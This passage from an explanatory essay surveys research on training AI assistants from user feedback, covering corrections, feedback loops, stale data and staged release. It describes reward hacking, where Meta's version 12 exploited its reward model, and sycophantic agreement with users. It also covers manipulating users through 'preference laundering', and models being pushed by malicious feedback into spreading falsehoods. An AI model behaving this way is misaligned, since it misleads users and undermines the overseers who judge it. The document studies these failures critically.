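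Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these behaviours, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward them. Later work with real feedback supports parts of the argument. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and that filtering the training data barely helped. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. Neither result shows that a released assistant has learned to single out vulnerable people.

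### Learning from corrections

A user's correction usually contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it may explain what was wrong. Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite its answers after reading users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the original answers. In a test with ten people, the trained model beat the original model 72.6% of the time.

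Much of the improvement came from training on new answers written without the complaints. The researchers had o3, an OpenAI model, compare each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on the new answers raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used the complaints raised it to 52.0%, about 6 points more.

The data also needed heavy filtering. The method gained 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 points without it in a comparable test. The filter relied on an existing reward model, so the judgements of earlier raters still affected what the assistant learned from its users. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than a similar amount from ten.

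A newer method skips the rewrites. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how probable the model finds each word of its answer before and after it sees the user's next message:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word } i \mid \text{conversation and next message})}{P(\text{word } i \mid \text{conversation})}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. Training makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative one less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.6 to 0.1, then $A_i = \log(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$, so the model learns to avoid that word. An unrelated next message hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

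The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on hard maths and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised the first score to 84.5 and lowered the second to 13.4. The gains from the feedback conversations are modest, and the method cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

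Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used users' complaints to create training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from WildChat, with and without seeing the user's complaint, and trained small models on each set. Using the complaints improved scores on a test of short questions, but lowered a Mistral model's score from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. They suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

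Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the language models judging the results are partly at fault. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The last column covers cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem.

| Model revising the answer | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
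|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge that checked whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on this data. It was much more reliable on errors the researchers had planted, but even then it often missed the corrected answer. GPT-4 scored the WildBench answers, so a similar weakness may have affected the earlier result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions, not training, so we don't yet know from their work how much a model can learn from complaints about hard requests.

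They also found that only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question, which matters more for questions of value. Someone who gets a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan one has corrected it for themselves, and most other people may have been happy with the original. Similarly, one widow asks the assistant to leave God out of it, but the next may want a prayer. If the company trains one default on such corrections, it has the same problem of hidden context that it had with paid raters.

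### When the data comes from the system itself

Feedback from users also depends on the version they have been using, because people who dislike it may leave. In the earlier example, 42% of target users preferred the secular reply to the religious one. Suppose the company makes the secular reply the default, and each month 90% of the users who prefer it stay, compared with 50% of the others. If nobody joins or changes their mind, the user base changes as follows.

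| | At release | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 668 | 485 |
| Share who prefer the secular reply | 42% | 57% | 70% |

If the company surveyed its current users after a month, most would say they like the default, and after two months approval would be even higher. The company could conclude it had chosen well even though it had lost more than half its users.

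People who stay may also bring the assistant more of the requests it already handles well. Their preferences may change too. Gârbacea describes a risk of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards what suits its maker and then appears to be serving those wishes. For example, an assistant that kept praising expensive funerals might create demand for them, which the company would then find in its data. Gârbacea argues that preference laundering could happen but does not measure how often it does.

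Nie and colleagues give some evidence of how quickly such data goes out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of raters' choices from that month's live chats with the characters, but only 50.3% from October's, about the same as guessing. Adding the new data restored its accuracy. The users, the characters' answers and the product may all have changed, so the figures don't show how much of the decline the system itself caused.

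The researchers also found that a new model can pick up an old model's habits directly from the conversations it trains on. During one training run, the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48, although the researchers had hidden all emojis from the reward model. The new model was copying the style of the earlier replies in those conversations.

Avoiding recent data is a poor solution. Meta trained one copy of a model on requests made to the latest version and another on requests made to earlier versions, and users engaged more with the first. Meta instead had paid raters, rather than users, judge answers in real conversations. Their judgements supplied the main reward, while users' thumbs ratings and continued use only helped to select training examples.

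Of the eight versions Meta released after launch, seven increased engagement. The exception, version 12, reduced it by 2.9%. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to exploit the reward model. But these results measure engagement, and a lonely person may chat for longer without being better off.

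### Releasing in stages

The funeral company can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it in this order:

1. Before anyone uses the new version, write down what to measure and which results would stop the release. Include things that users can't judge, such as whether a registrar considers the advice correct and whether the assistant agrees with people who are wrong. Give experienced testers the power to block the release even if users like it.
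2. Start with a few funeral homes that serve different kinds of families, for example by religion, age and language. Volunteers alone are a poor test group, since they are probably keener on the assistant than most.
3. In each place, assign people at random to the old or new version. Meta typically gives each version to 10% of users and compares them over a week. A small company will need longer to collect enough conversations, and some harms take more than a week to appear.
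4. Keep the old version ready and practise switching back, which took OpenAI about a day.
5. Count everyone who started, including those who left after one message. A few weeks later, ask a random sample of them, with their consent, whether the advice was right and why they stopped.
6. Expand only if the results stay within the limits, and repeat the measurements at each stage. Use factual corrections to improve answers for everyone once an expert has confirmed them, but apply corrections of taste only to the person who made them.

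The fifth step is easy to get wrong because a measure can improve when people leave. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 people to each version. With the old version, 500 people write an average of 10 messages each. With the new one, 400 people write an average of 12. Messages per active person have risen by 20%, but total messages have fallen from 5,000 to 4,800, and 100 fewer people are using the assistant. Meta reports one figure for people who use a model and another for everyone assigned to it, and the second would show the loss.

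Even from the second figure, the company could not tell why people left. A family usually has one funeral to arrange, so many people will stop writing because they have finished. The company could ask some of those who left to reread their conversation and choose between the reply they received and two or three alternatives. Some won't answer, and they may be the ones the assistant hurt most, so the company should record how many people in each group responded and not treat silence as approval.
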